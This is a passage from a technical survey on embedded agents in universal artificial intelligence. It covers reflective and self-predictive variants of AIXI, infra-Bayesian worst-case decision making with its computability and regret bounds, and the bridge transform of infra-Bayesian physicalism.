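Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior's weights to be computable to any precision and to sum to one. This excludes the weights 2^(−K), which are only lower semicomputable and sum to less than one. A player that sampled from them might never draw an environment. Completing the mixture can make up for this deficit, but Thompson sampling needs the individual weights, and it is unclear whether they would sum to one after the oracle completed each of them.

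The most demanding assumption is that all players use the same oracle. Suppose two players each get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side of a coin. A reflective oracle may predict heads for both players, tails for both, or an even mixture for both. If the players share an oracle that predicts heads, they both choose heads. But if each has its own oracle, one oracle may predict heads for both players and the other tails for both. Each player is then certain of the other's choice and wrong about it. Repeating the game may not help, because a player that uses a different oracle may be outside the class that its opponent considers.

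Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify for separate players. They find the assumption more reasonable for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment, and speculate that it might also be reasonable for members of the same culture.

### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective AIXI can predict an exact copy of itself elsewhere in its world, but it does not predict its own actions. It is still a Cartesian agent in that it treats its actions as inputs to the environment and assumes it will choose all the later ones too.

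*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions. Besides the mixture ξ over environments, it has a mixture ζ over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that ζ will choose all later actions. It therefore optimizes only the current action and predicts the rest, whereas AIXI searches through all future plans. Self-AIXI was meant to model systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the moves its own search would find. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

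Catt and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's tends to zero. One assumption is that the policies in ζ include Self-AIXI's own. Catt and colleagues note that one can add the environment mixture ξ to its own class, because a mixture of ξ with itself is still ξ. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to the policy class is harder, because it changes ζ and therefore the predicted values, which may change the policy being added. They leave the choice of policy class to future work.

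Wyeth and colleagues show that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute the mixture of all policies that such machines can follow, and can choose between actions with a single oracle query, as before. This version of Self-AIXI randomizes when actions tie and belongs to the class of policies it mixes over. Its action probabilities are limit computable if the oracle is.

The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", limits how badly the agent would do after actions it does not usually take. The expected shortfall after the worst action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the actions it does take. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the worst action's shortfall can be only about one per cent larger. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that requiring this essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent on an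 island that wants to reach a better one.

The agent swims well, but once it is in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that plans ahead intends to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 1. An agent that predicts its own behaviour, and gives itself only a 40 per cent chance of swimming, values jumping at 0.4 and stays. Because it stays, it never learns that it would have swum, since it would have taken the best action once in the water.

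There is also some doubt about which rule Catt and colleagues intended. Suppose ζ gives equal weight to a policy that always takes α and one that always takes β. If considering α counts as evidence about the agent's own policy, the agent expects to take α from then on. If not, it still gives both policies equal weight. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one of the published formulas leaves out the update on the action being considered, which appears to be a mistake.

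### One model for actions and percepts

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* removes the separation between the two mixtures without an oracle. Its "joint AIXI" applies the ordinary universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The agent's past actions count as evidence about the world, since hypotheses that predicted them gain weight. The agent still plans like AIXI, as if it will control every later action.

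With a computable discount, the argument that places AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy also applies to joint AIXI. An ε-optimal version is Δ⁰₂, and an exactly optimal version that breaks ties in a fixed order is Δ⁰₃.

Joint AIXI loses the guarantee that it will learn. Its hypotheses have to explain its actions as well as its percepts, and its policy may be too hard to compute for any of them to do so. The paper therefore considers the worst possible sequence of actions. In one simple environment, each percept repeats the preceding action. AIXI learns this quickly, but for some incomputable sequences of actions the joint model never becomes reliable, because the probability it gives to the correct percept is infinitely often below some fixed number less than one.

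Normalizing the distribution fixes this by making the predictions converge in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. In the example, the joint model must therefore be losing probability to hypotheses in which the history ends, rather than to wrong predictions of the next percept. It is an open question whether joint AIXI would ever take the harmful actions, and whether normalization helps when the environment is random.

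Wyeth's "self-reflective AIXI" combines a joint model with a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses are all the joint distributions over actions and percepts that machines with the oracle can produce. Like Self-AIXI, it optimizes only the current action, choosing the one with the highest expected future reward conditional on taking it. Wyeth notes that a machine with the oracle can follow this policy, using essentially the same trick as for reflective AIXI. If such a machine can also simulate the environment, the agent's history is distributed according to one of its hypotheses, and the standard learning theorems apply.

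| Agent | What it predicts | How it chooses | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts, given its actions | Plans all its later actions | Δ⁰₂ |
| Self-AIXI with an oracle | Actions and percepts, in two mixtures | Optimizes one action and predicts the rest | Δ⁰₂ |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts, in one mixture | Plans all its later actions | Δ⁰₃, or Δ⁰₂ if ε-optimal |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts, in one mixture | Optimizes one action and predicts the rest | Δ⁰₂ |

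The bounds for the three agents with an oracle hold if the oracle is limit computable. Among these agents, predicting one's own actions does not raise the level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

With a reflective oracle, it also matters little whether the agent has one joint mixture over its policy and its world or a separate mixture for each. Wyeth shows that the joint mixture and the product of the separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor. The separate mixtures can represent the joint one because each can use the whole history of actions and percepts. An agent that starts by treating its policy and its world as unrelated can therefore learn that they are connected, and vice versa.

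An agent benefits from predicting its own actions when something else may interfere with them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI keeps returning to such a room because it always assumes when planning that it will behave properly there. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its history that it acts badly in the room, and stay out.

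But an agent that can learn to distrust itself may do so without good reason. Wyeth stated a theorem that self-reflective AIXI is nearly optimal in a deterministic environment if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own rule. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken because the agent may underrate actions it does not take. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

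In the island example, suppose the agent gives probability 0.999 to following its own rule, which currently tells it to stay, and 0.001 to a malfunction that makes it jump half the time and then sink. Only a malfunctioning agent jumps, so given that it jumps, the agent is certain it will sink. It therefore values jumping at 0 and stays, as we assumed its rule tells it to. The agent gets only half of what it could, even though it trusts itself almost completely and would swim if it jumped.

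### Similar agents as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of games on joint prediction. Its agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which combines the agent's own policy with its environment, including any other agents. The agents choose actions either by planning ahead or by improving on their predictions of themselves, as Self-AIXI does. In both cases they reason evidentially, treating their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

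Two copies of the same agent might play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as fixed always does better by defecting. If the agent instead believes that its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability m, its expected payoff is 3m from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, from defecting. Cooperating is then better whenever m is above 5/7.

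Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours beliefs of this kind. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same program can be used for both agents. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This alone doesn't make m large enough for the agent to cooperate.

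The equilibria also differ from those of reflective AIXI. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach such equilibria if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. This guarantee is limited because experience corrects only predictions about what actually happens. If both copies always defect because each believes that m is 0.6, they may predict each other perfectly and never learn what would have happened if they had cooperated. Under additional conditions, the agents approach an "embedded equilibrium", in which their beliefs about similarity are correct.

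Meulemans and colleagues introduce the Reflective Universal Inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles for satisfying the grain of truth condition. This predictor's hypotheses include all computable universes, as well as universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists, but existence alone does not determine a level on the arithmetical hierarchy, since some reflective oracles are outside it.

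### Where the boundary remains

Even the agents that predict their own actions receive a history already divided into actions and percepts, and assume that the current choice is theirs. If a fault always swaps two actions, self-reflective AIXI evaluates and selects the action that appears in its history after the swap. Wyeth considers this reasonable, since a decision theory is supposed to determine which action the agent would want if it had control. But the agent's rule doesn't help it work out which signal to send to get that action.

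The oracle isn't located anywhere in the world either. An agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from a calculator or a notebook. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how an agent should use limited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* mentions the related problem that it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat the prospect of improving its own program.

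Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. The machine can then read, alter or erase the agent like any other data. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* grants that this model seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but questions whether a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

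## The cost of infra-Bayesian worst-case decisions

A reflective oracle lets an agent have a complete hypothesis about a world that contains agents like itself. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis may instead leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. If a program can gradually rule out the measures that a hypothesis excludes, the agent is no further from computable than AIXI, even though finding the worst case seems to require a search through infinitely many probability measures, each an infinite object.

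### Choosing when the odds are unknown

Where a Bayesian has a single probability measure, an infra-Bayesian agent has a credal set, which is a closed convex set of measures. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" that it contains their limits. The lower expectation of a utility function f over a credal set K is the smallest expected utility that any member gives:

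E̲(f) = min{μ ∈ K} E_μ(f)

The agent takes the action with the highest lower expectation, a rule known as maximin.

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability p between 0.3 and 0.6. Action α gives a reward of 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while action β always gives 0.4. The expected reward of α is p, so its lower expectation is 0.3 and the agent takes β. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over this interval would value α at 0.45 and take it.

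Now let β pay 1 on tails and nothing on heads. Its lower expectation is 0.4, because tails has a probability of at least 0.4. Exactly one of the two bets always wins, but their lower expectations add up to only 0.7. The missing 0.3 is the width of the interval. If the agent chooses between the bets by flipping its own fair coin, it wins with probability one half whatever p is, which is more than either bet guarantees alone. This works only if p cannot depend on which bet the agent makes. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), p can depend on the bet, because nature chooses from a separate set of distributions for each action. Randomizing would then guarantee only 0.35, the average of 0.3 and 0.4.

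Appel and Kosoy's motivation is that the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it, so no hypothesis the agent can handle describes the world exactly. In one of their examples, a robot that shares a house with people can predict its own movements and those of objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe the people's behaviour only by a set of possibilities. A simpler case is the hypothesis that every second bit of a sequence is 0, with no claim about the other bits. Its credal set includes measures that no program could compute, but the hypothesis itself fits on one line. An agent that holds it can bet safely on every second bit, even if a more powerful agent chooses the rest.

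The agent therefore needs a true hypothesis, but it need not be complete. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, present this as a way to solve the grain of truth problem. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best worst-case value under a true hypothesis. If its only hypothesis is that p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, it can take the sure 0.4 forever, even if heads comes up 60 per cent of the time. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with several hypotheses has to do about as well as the highest such value among the true ones. If it also considers the hypothesis that p is between 0.5 and 0.6, and this is true, it must learn to bet on heads.

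Learning requires a new rule for updating, because ordinary conditioning can make a worst-case agent abandon its best plan. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and in both a light turns green or red with equal probability. On green, the agent can either take a sure 0.3 or make a bet that pays 1 in world A and nothing in world B. On red, it receives nothing in world A and 1 in world B. At the start, a plan to bet is worth 0.5 in both worlds, while a plan to take the sure payment is worth only 0.15 in world A, so the agent plans to bet. But if the light turns green and the agent simply conditions on this, the bet is worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent takes the 0.3 instead.

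The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping a record of what each world would have paid on red. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) stores each measure with a scale λ and an offset b, and calculates its value as λ · E_μ(f) + b. After green, both worlds have a scale of 0.5, and world B also has an offset of 0.5. The bet is again worth 0.5 in both worlds, so the agent keeps to its plan.

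### A quantifier over measures

"The lower expectation is greater than q" is a claim about every measure in K. A measure is an infinite list of probabilities, one for each finite string, so the claim quantifies over infinite objects, and such quantifiers can lead outside the arithmetical hierarchy. For example, if the nodes of a computable tree may have infinitely many children, then in general no formula that quantifies only over numbers can express that the tree has no infinite path. If every node has at most two children, the claim is only Σ⁰₁, because by König's lemma such a tree has no infinite path exactly when it stops at some finite depth, and a program can search for that depth.

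Measures on sequences of percepts resemble the second kind of tree, because there are finitely many percepts and the space of measures is compact. No published work seems to place infra-Bayesian agents on the arithmetical hierarchy. The levels below come from a new, unreviewed derivation that uses standard lemmas in computable analysis.

Suppose a program can approximate K from outside, meaning that it can list conditions that together rule out every measure outside K and none inside it. Each condition concerns finitely many probabilities, such as "heads has probability below 0.29". Let f be a utility function that a program can compute to any precision from a long enough part of the history. Another program can then list conditions that each guarantee an expected utility above q. This follows from *Computability of probability measures and Martin-Lof randomness over metric spaces* (2007),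 which proves that a program can approximate an integral from below, given descriptions of the measure and the function.

If the lower expectation is greater than q, every measure is either outside K or has an expected utility above q, so it meets at least one of the listed conditions. Because the space of measures is compact, finitely many of these conditions cover it. A program can therefore check longer and longer finite lists of conditions and halt when one covers the whole space. If the lower expectation is at most q, the worst measure in K meets none of the conditions, so the program runs forever. "The lower expectation is greater than q" is therefore Σ⁰₁. *Dynamics and abstract computability* (2009) states the general lemma behind this, for any lower semicomputable function on a set of this kind.

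For the coin, the program can rule out p < 0.3 − 1/k and p > 0.6 + 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To confirm that the lower expectation of a bet on heads is greater than 0.29, it must rule out every p ≤ 0.29, which it has done once k reaches 101. It can never confirm that the lower expectation is greater than 0.3, because it never rules out p = 0.3.

### How the level depends on access to the set

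Approximation from outside gives lower bounds on the lower expectation, but not upper bounds. Suppose a program rules out biases outside the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, and also rules out every bias below 0.6 if program n halts. The lower expectation of a bet on heads is then 0.6 if program n halts and 0.3 otherwise, so calculating it to within 0.1 for every n would solve the halting problem.

If a program can instead list members of K that come arbitrarily close to all the others, it can approximate the lower expectation from above, since adding a member never raises the minimum. With both kinds of access, the lower expectation is computable. *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017) proves this for a single coin toss when the ends of the interval and the payoffs are computable.

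The argument also works if the program that rules out measures has an oracle for Σ⁰ₙ₋₁ problems, in which case the lower expectation is Σ⁰ₙ. *Effective recurrence for computable measure-preserving transformations* (2026) calls such functions n-lower-semicomputable and shows that they are computable in the corresponding sense one level up.

K can have a short definition even when its lower expectations are outside the arithmetical hierarchy. Suppose the statements of arithmetic are numbered, and consider the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth statement is true and 0 otherwise. Two alternating quantifiers are enough to state conditions that only this sequence meets. The bits must be correct for simple equations and obey the rules for "not" and "and", and the bit for "there is an x such that ..." must be 1 exactly when some number x makes the rest true. Let K contain only the measure that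 produces this sequence with certainty. Then K is closed and convex, and the lower expectation of the nth bit is the bit itself. Alfred Tarski's theorem puts arithmetical truth outside the arithmetical hierarchy, so the lower expectations, as a function of n, are outside it too. *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) describes a similar problem for sets of measures defined by interval forecasts, where a compactness argument may fail if the forecasts have no effective description.

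For an agent, the simplest case is one in which nature chooses afresh at every step from a credal set K(h, a) that depends on the history and the action. The best guaranteed total from history h on is

N(h) = max{a} min{p ∈ K(h, a)} Σ{e} p(e) · (γₜ r + N(hae))

Assume that the discount is computable. Looking further ahead can only add reward, and ruling out more distributions can only raise the minimum, so approximation from outside makes N lower semicomputable. The worst case has not added a quantifier. But the agent still has to compare actions, which may tie, so the proofs for AIXI give these upper bounds:

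| Access to the credal sets | Lower expectation | ε-optimal policy | Exactly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outside and inside | Computable | Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂ |
| From outside only | Approximable from below | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ |
| From inside only | Approximable from above | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ |
| From outside, with an oracle for Σ⁰ₙ₋₁ problems | Σ⁰ₙ | Δ⁰ₙ₊₁ | Δ⁰ₙ₊₂ |

With access from outside only, no general method can make the ε-optimal policy computable. Suppose the history encodes n, and the agent chooses between a reward of 0.45 forever and one toss of the coin that depends on program n. Heads gives a reward of 1 forever. The toss is better than the fixed reward by 0.15 if program n halts and worse by 0.15 if it does not. A policy within 0.1 of the best value after every history therefore solves the halting problem.

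Many hypotheses connect nature's choices at different steps, for example by assuming that the same unknown coin is tossed every time. The agent must then evaluate whole policies. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate the lower expectation of any policy to any precision, because it can use the oracle to determine which regions K avoids. It can then build an exactly optimal policy one history at a time, always taking the first action that still allows the best possible value. This requires testing two numbers for equality, which takes an oracle one level higher, so the policy is Δ⁰₃. A policy whose value at the start is within ε of the best needs only a finite table of actions, since the distant future has little effect on that value, and a program can converge to such a table.

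One can even define an infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI at the same level, by taking a weighted sum of the lower expectations for all credal sets that programs can approximate from outside. Some programs rule out every measure, and one cannot remove exactly these programs from the list in advance. But if one assigns such an empty hypothesis the maximum value, the agent's estimate of it rises to the same number for every policy, so it does not affect the choice of policy.

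### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI can be described as a worst-case agent. Its belief is a semimeasure, so its probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the standard definition of value treats the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Wyeth and Hutter see no strong argument for this reading and propose to treat the missing probability as ignorance. They replace the semimeasure ν with its core, the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as ν does. If ν gives heads 0.3 and tails 0.4, the core contains every coin whose probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6.

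To value a nonnegative utility function f, they use the Choquet integral

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

Suppose a bet on this coin pays 1 on heads and 0.2 on tails. It always pays at least 0.2, and it pays 0.8 more on heads, to which the semimeasure assigns probability 0.3. The Choquet integral is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.44. The minimum expectation over the core is the same, since a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 gives 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.44. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that the two are equal for all semimeasures of this kind.

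If rewards are nonnegative and can be zero, the worst continuation of a history is zero reward forever, which has the same value as the world ending. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals the recursive value that AIXI maximizes. AIXI is therefore a maximin agent for a certain credal set, and its pessimism does not raise its level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

The two readings can lead to different actions if the smallest reward is above zero. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a probability of one half of ending the world before the reward arrives. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1, which is better than the 2/3 from always taking action 2 if the missing probability means death. But if it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a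 reward of 1 at every step. This adds another 2/3, which raises the value of action 2 to 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

Interpreting the missing probability as ignorance rather than death also has an advantage for computability. Negative rewards can stop the value from being lower semicomputable under the death interpretation. Bounded negative rewards cause no such difficulty under the ignorance interpretation, because one can add a constant to the utility to make it nonnegative, then subtract that constant from the lower expectation.

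Wyeth and Hutter's theorem that Choquet values are lower semicomputable fits the compactness argument, because a program can approximate the core of a lower semicomputable ν from outside. The program rules out a measure once the measure gives some string less probability than a known lower bound on ν for that string. Wyeth and Hutter also require the utility function to be continuous, because otherwise there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent that does not discount receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. No policy is optimal, because pressing one step later always gives a higher reward and never pressing gives no reward.

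The core also shows that the Δ⁰₃ bound for exactly optimal policies cannot in general be lowered to Δ⁰₂. The proof that AIXI is not limit computable for some mixture builds an environment that is a lower semicomputable semimeasure with rewards of 0 and 1. Replacing this environment with its core leaves all values unchanged, so no optimal policy for the resulting credal set is limit computable.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. One could instead look for a principled way to normalize the semimeasure, as Solomonoff did.

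### Running time

With finitely many states, a finite horizon and rational numbers, all these planning problems are computable, but some take far longer than others. The lower expectation over a credal set on finitely many outcomes is an easy case. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that linear programming computes it efficiently.

When a decision problem has several steps, the worst case and the work needed to compute it depend on whether the unknown probabilities can change between steps. Suppose an agent is paid 1 if two coin tosses differ, and the probability p of heads is only known to lie between 0.3 and 0.6. If p can change between tosses, we can work backwards from the second toss. After heads, the lowest probability of tails is 0.4, and after tails, the lowest probability of heads is 0.3. The lower expectation is therefore the minimum of 0.4p + 0.3(1 − p) over the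 first toss's p, which is 0.33. If both tosses share the same p, it is the minimum of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42. The backward calculation handles one state at a time, so a robust Markov decision process with S states, A actions and H steps requires only about S · A · H small minimizations. A shared bias requires minimizing a polynomial. With one coin, a program can carry out this minimization, as *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) observes for a similar test.

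With many shared coins, the problem is NP-hard, so it is believed to have no fast algorithm. The proof encodes a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", representing each variable by a coin whose bias can be anything from 0 to 1. A process picks a clause at random and tosses its three coins, and the payoff is 1 if the results make the clause false and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is linear in each bias separately, so some worst case has every bias at 0 or 1, which amounts to making each variable true or false. The lower expectation is therefore 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and deciding whether one exists is the NP-hard problem 3-SAT. This makes robust planning with unrestricted uncertainty sets hard even when the agent has no choices to make.

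An agent also loses reward while it learns. Researchers measure this loss by regret, the difference between the reward the true hypothesis guarantees over T rounds and the reward the agent collects. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies repeated choices between actions, or "arms", whose outcomes follow credal sets. It gives an algorithm whose regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, but leaves open when the algorithm can run efficiently. Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of length H. Over T episodes, their regret is about H√(S³AT), which for large T improves on an earlier bound that grew as T^(2/3). They say their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T. An earlier polynomial-time method does so only if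 the agent can observe nature's choices.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time result for a special case. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the arm and the average outcome must satisfy. The learner does not know the equations, so it keeps an ellipsoid of combinations it considers possible and chooses an arm with a high guaranteed reward according to this estimate. It plays the arm repeatedly, and if the average outcome is too far from what the ellipsoid allows, it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only as the logarithm of T. The regret is again about √T. Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this from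 T^(2/3), and that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix from their notes.

Regret must grow no faster than T raised to a fixed power less than 1, where T is the number of rounds. If any growth slower than T were allowed, a polynomial time limit would mean little, because a learner could postpone an exponentially long calculation until enough rounds had passed for it to fit within the limit.

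Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to let the outcomes lie in a simplex, the set of all probability distributions on a finite set. Linear programming can still compute the guaranteed reward of any single arm, but this reward is a convex function of the arm and can have many local maxima, so finding the best arm is hard. The problem also becomes hard if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations include products of the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

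### Experiments with small agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent represents each set of measures by its corners, which are enough to find the minimum expectation, and its updates never create new corners. That doesn't show that the method scales, because a weighted mixture of 30 hypotheses with two corners each can have 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, even though its lower expectation is the weighted sum of the 30 hypotheses' minima.

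In one experiment with a two-armed bandit, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. In the worst case, this is 0.3 less than the expected reward of the better arm, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can fall 0.5 short. But each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

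They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with $10 if it expects the agent to leave a transparent box containing $1. The agent correctly takes only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and both boxes when it is below. This tests whether the agent can handle an environment that depends on its policy. The agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy, so it has no uncertainty over which to take a worst case.

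The trap experiment is a better test of worst-case choice. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000 at each pull. The reported losses imply a chance of one per cent and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents below always take the action with the highest expected reward:

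| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it learns which arm has the higher average reward and then avoids that arm, so its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The Bayesian's average regret is also lower, despite its rare disasters. Even if the Bayesian pulled the trapped arm 100 times in every risky run, its expected regret in those runs would be 960, which would add only about 10 to its average across all runs.

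## The cost of infra-Bayesian physicalism

The infra-Bayesian agents described so far exchange actions and percepts with a world outside them. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which a hypothesis describes the physical world together with the outputs of programs. The agent locates itself in this world by working out where its own program runs. In a 2022 interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked Kosoy whether one could compute what such an agent does. She answered that this depends on the prior, as it does for ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the general question is "very much open".

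No later work seems to place the theory on the arithmetical hierarchy. The bounds below come from a new, unreviewed derivation. The agent has the same upper bounds as other infra-Bayesian agents if there are finitely many programs and physical states, but there is no proven upper bound for infinitely many.

### Programs and physical states

A Cartesian hypothesis has to predict the agent's percepts, so besides the laws of physics it needs rules that translate particles or fields into, say, the pixels of the agent's camera. These rules may be longer than the laws themselves, and they distort which hypotheses count as simple. If someone throws a towel over the camera, all its pixels go black. For AIXI, "the laws of physics change when all pixels are black" is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. Stated in terms of particles, the same rule would be extremely contrived, because it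 would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe.

Kosoy and Appel avoid translation rules by describing the world in terms that do not depend on the agent. They start with a list of programs, which includes the agent's program applied to each possible history. A computational universe is a table that gives an output for every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such tables. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A second set, Φ, contains the possible physical states, each of which can be a whole history of the world. Each hypothesis may use its own Φ, so one can describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

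The tables give an output even for programs that never halt. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, since the agent will never see evidence about such an output. The definition therefore doesn't require determining which programs halt. But if the list contains all programs, no program can compute a table that is right about every program that halts, because such a table would be PA, like the table of a reflective oracle. A program can still approximate the set of correct tables from outside by running all programs and rejecting each table that disagrees with an output it finds.

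A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a closed convex set of measures on pairs (y, x), where y is a table in Γ and x is a state in Φ. The measures may have total mass below 1, but at least one has total mass 1. Whenever Θ contains a measure, it also contains every smaller one. Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is the highest expected loss over Θ.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, a set α of tables that the physical world does not distinguish. The world runs a program if every table in α gives the same output for it. If the tables disagree, nothing in the world depends on which output is right.

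Formally, the transform Br(Θ) contains every measure ω on triples (y, α, x), with a total of at most 1, that meets two conditions. It gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α, and

for every map s: Γ → Γ, pr(χ · (s × id)∗ω) ∈ Θ

Here (s × id)∗ replaces each table y with s(y) and leaves α and x unchanged. The factor χ discards any weight for which s(y) is not in α, and pr drops α from what remains. If the world contains no information about which table in α is right, exchanging one for another should always give something the hypothesis allows.

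In the smallest example, there is one program P, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp. The lamp is lit with probability 0.2 if P outputs 0, and with probability 0.7 if P outputs 1. The hypothesis makes no claim about the output. There are four maps from {0, 1} to itself:

- The constant map to 0 moves all the weight on α = {0, 1} to output 0. That weight can therefore be at most 0.2 with the lamp lit and 0.8 with the lamp dark.
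- The constant map to 1 limits the same weight to 0.7 with the lamp lit and 0.3 with the lamp dark.
- The identity map requires that the original measure, without α, belong to the hypothesis.
- The map that swaps 0 and 1 sets no further limit here.

The total weight on α = {0, 1} is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the world runs P with probability at least 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, the greatest possible probability that the program does not run is one minus the total variation distance. This distance is the most that the probability of any physical event can differ between the two outputs. P certainly runs if the lamp is lit exactly when P outputs 1, but it may not run at all if the lamp behaves the same way for both outputs.

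The agent uses the same test to find itself. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the physical world depends on how the agent's program responds to a red room.

The transform needs a hypothesis that leaves the outputs of programs open. Kosoy remarks that the transform degenerates for an ordinary probability distribution, because every program then more or less always runs. Suppose the agent gives each output of P probability 1/2 and the lamp ignores P. If a full probability measure put any weight on α = {0, 1}, one of the constant maps would move that weight to an output that already had weight 1/2, and the output's total weight would exceed what the hypothesis allows. P therefore runs in every full measure in the transform, although nothing in the world depends on P.

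An ordinary distribution also makes it impossible to compare policies. An agent that is certain of its own policy gives every other policy no weight, so those policies all have an expected loss of 0 and look perfect. One therefore cannot make the theory easier to compute by replacing the sets of measures with single distributions.

### What the maps cost in the finite case

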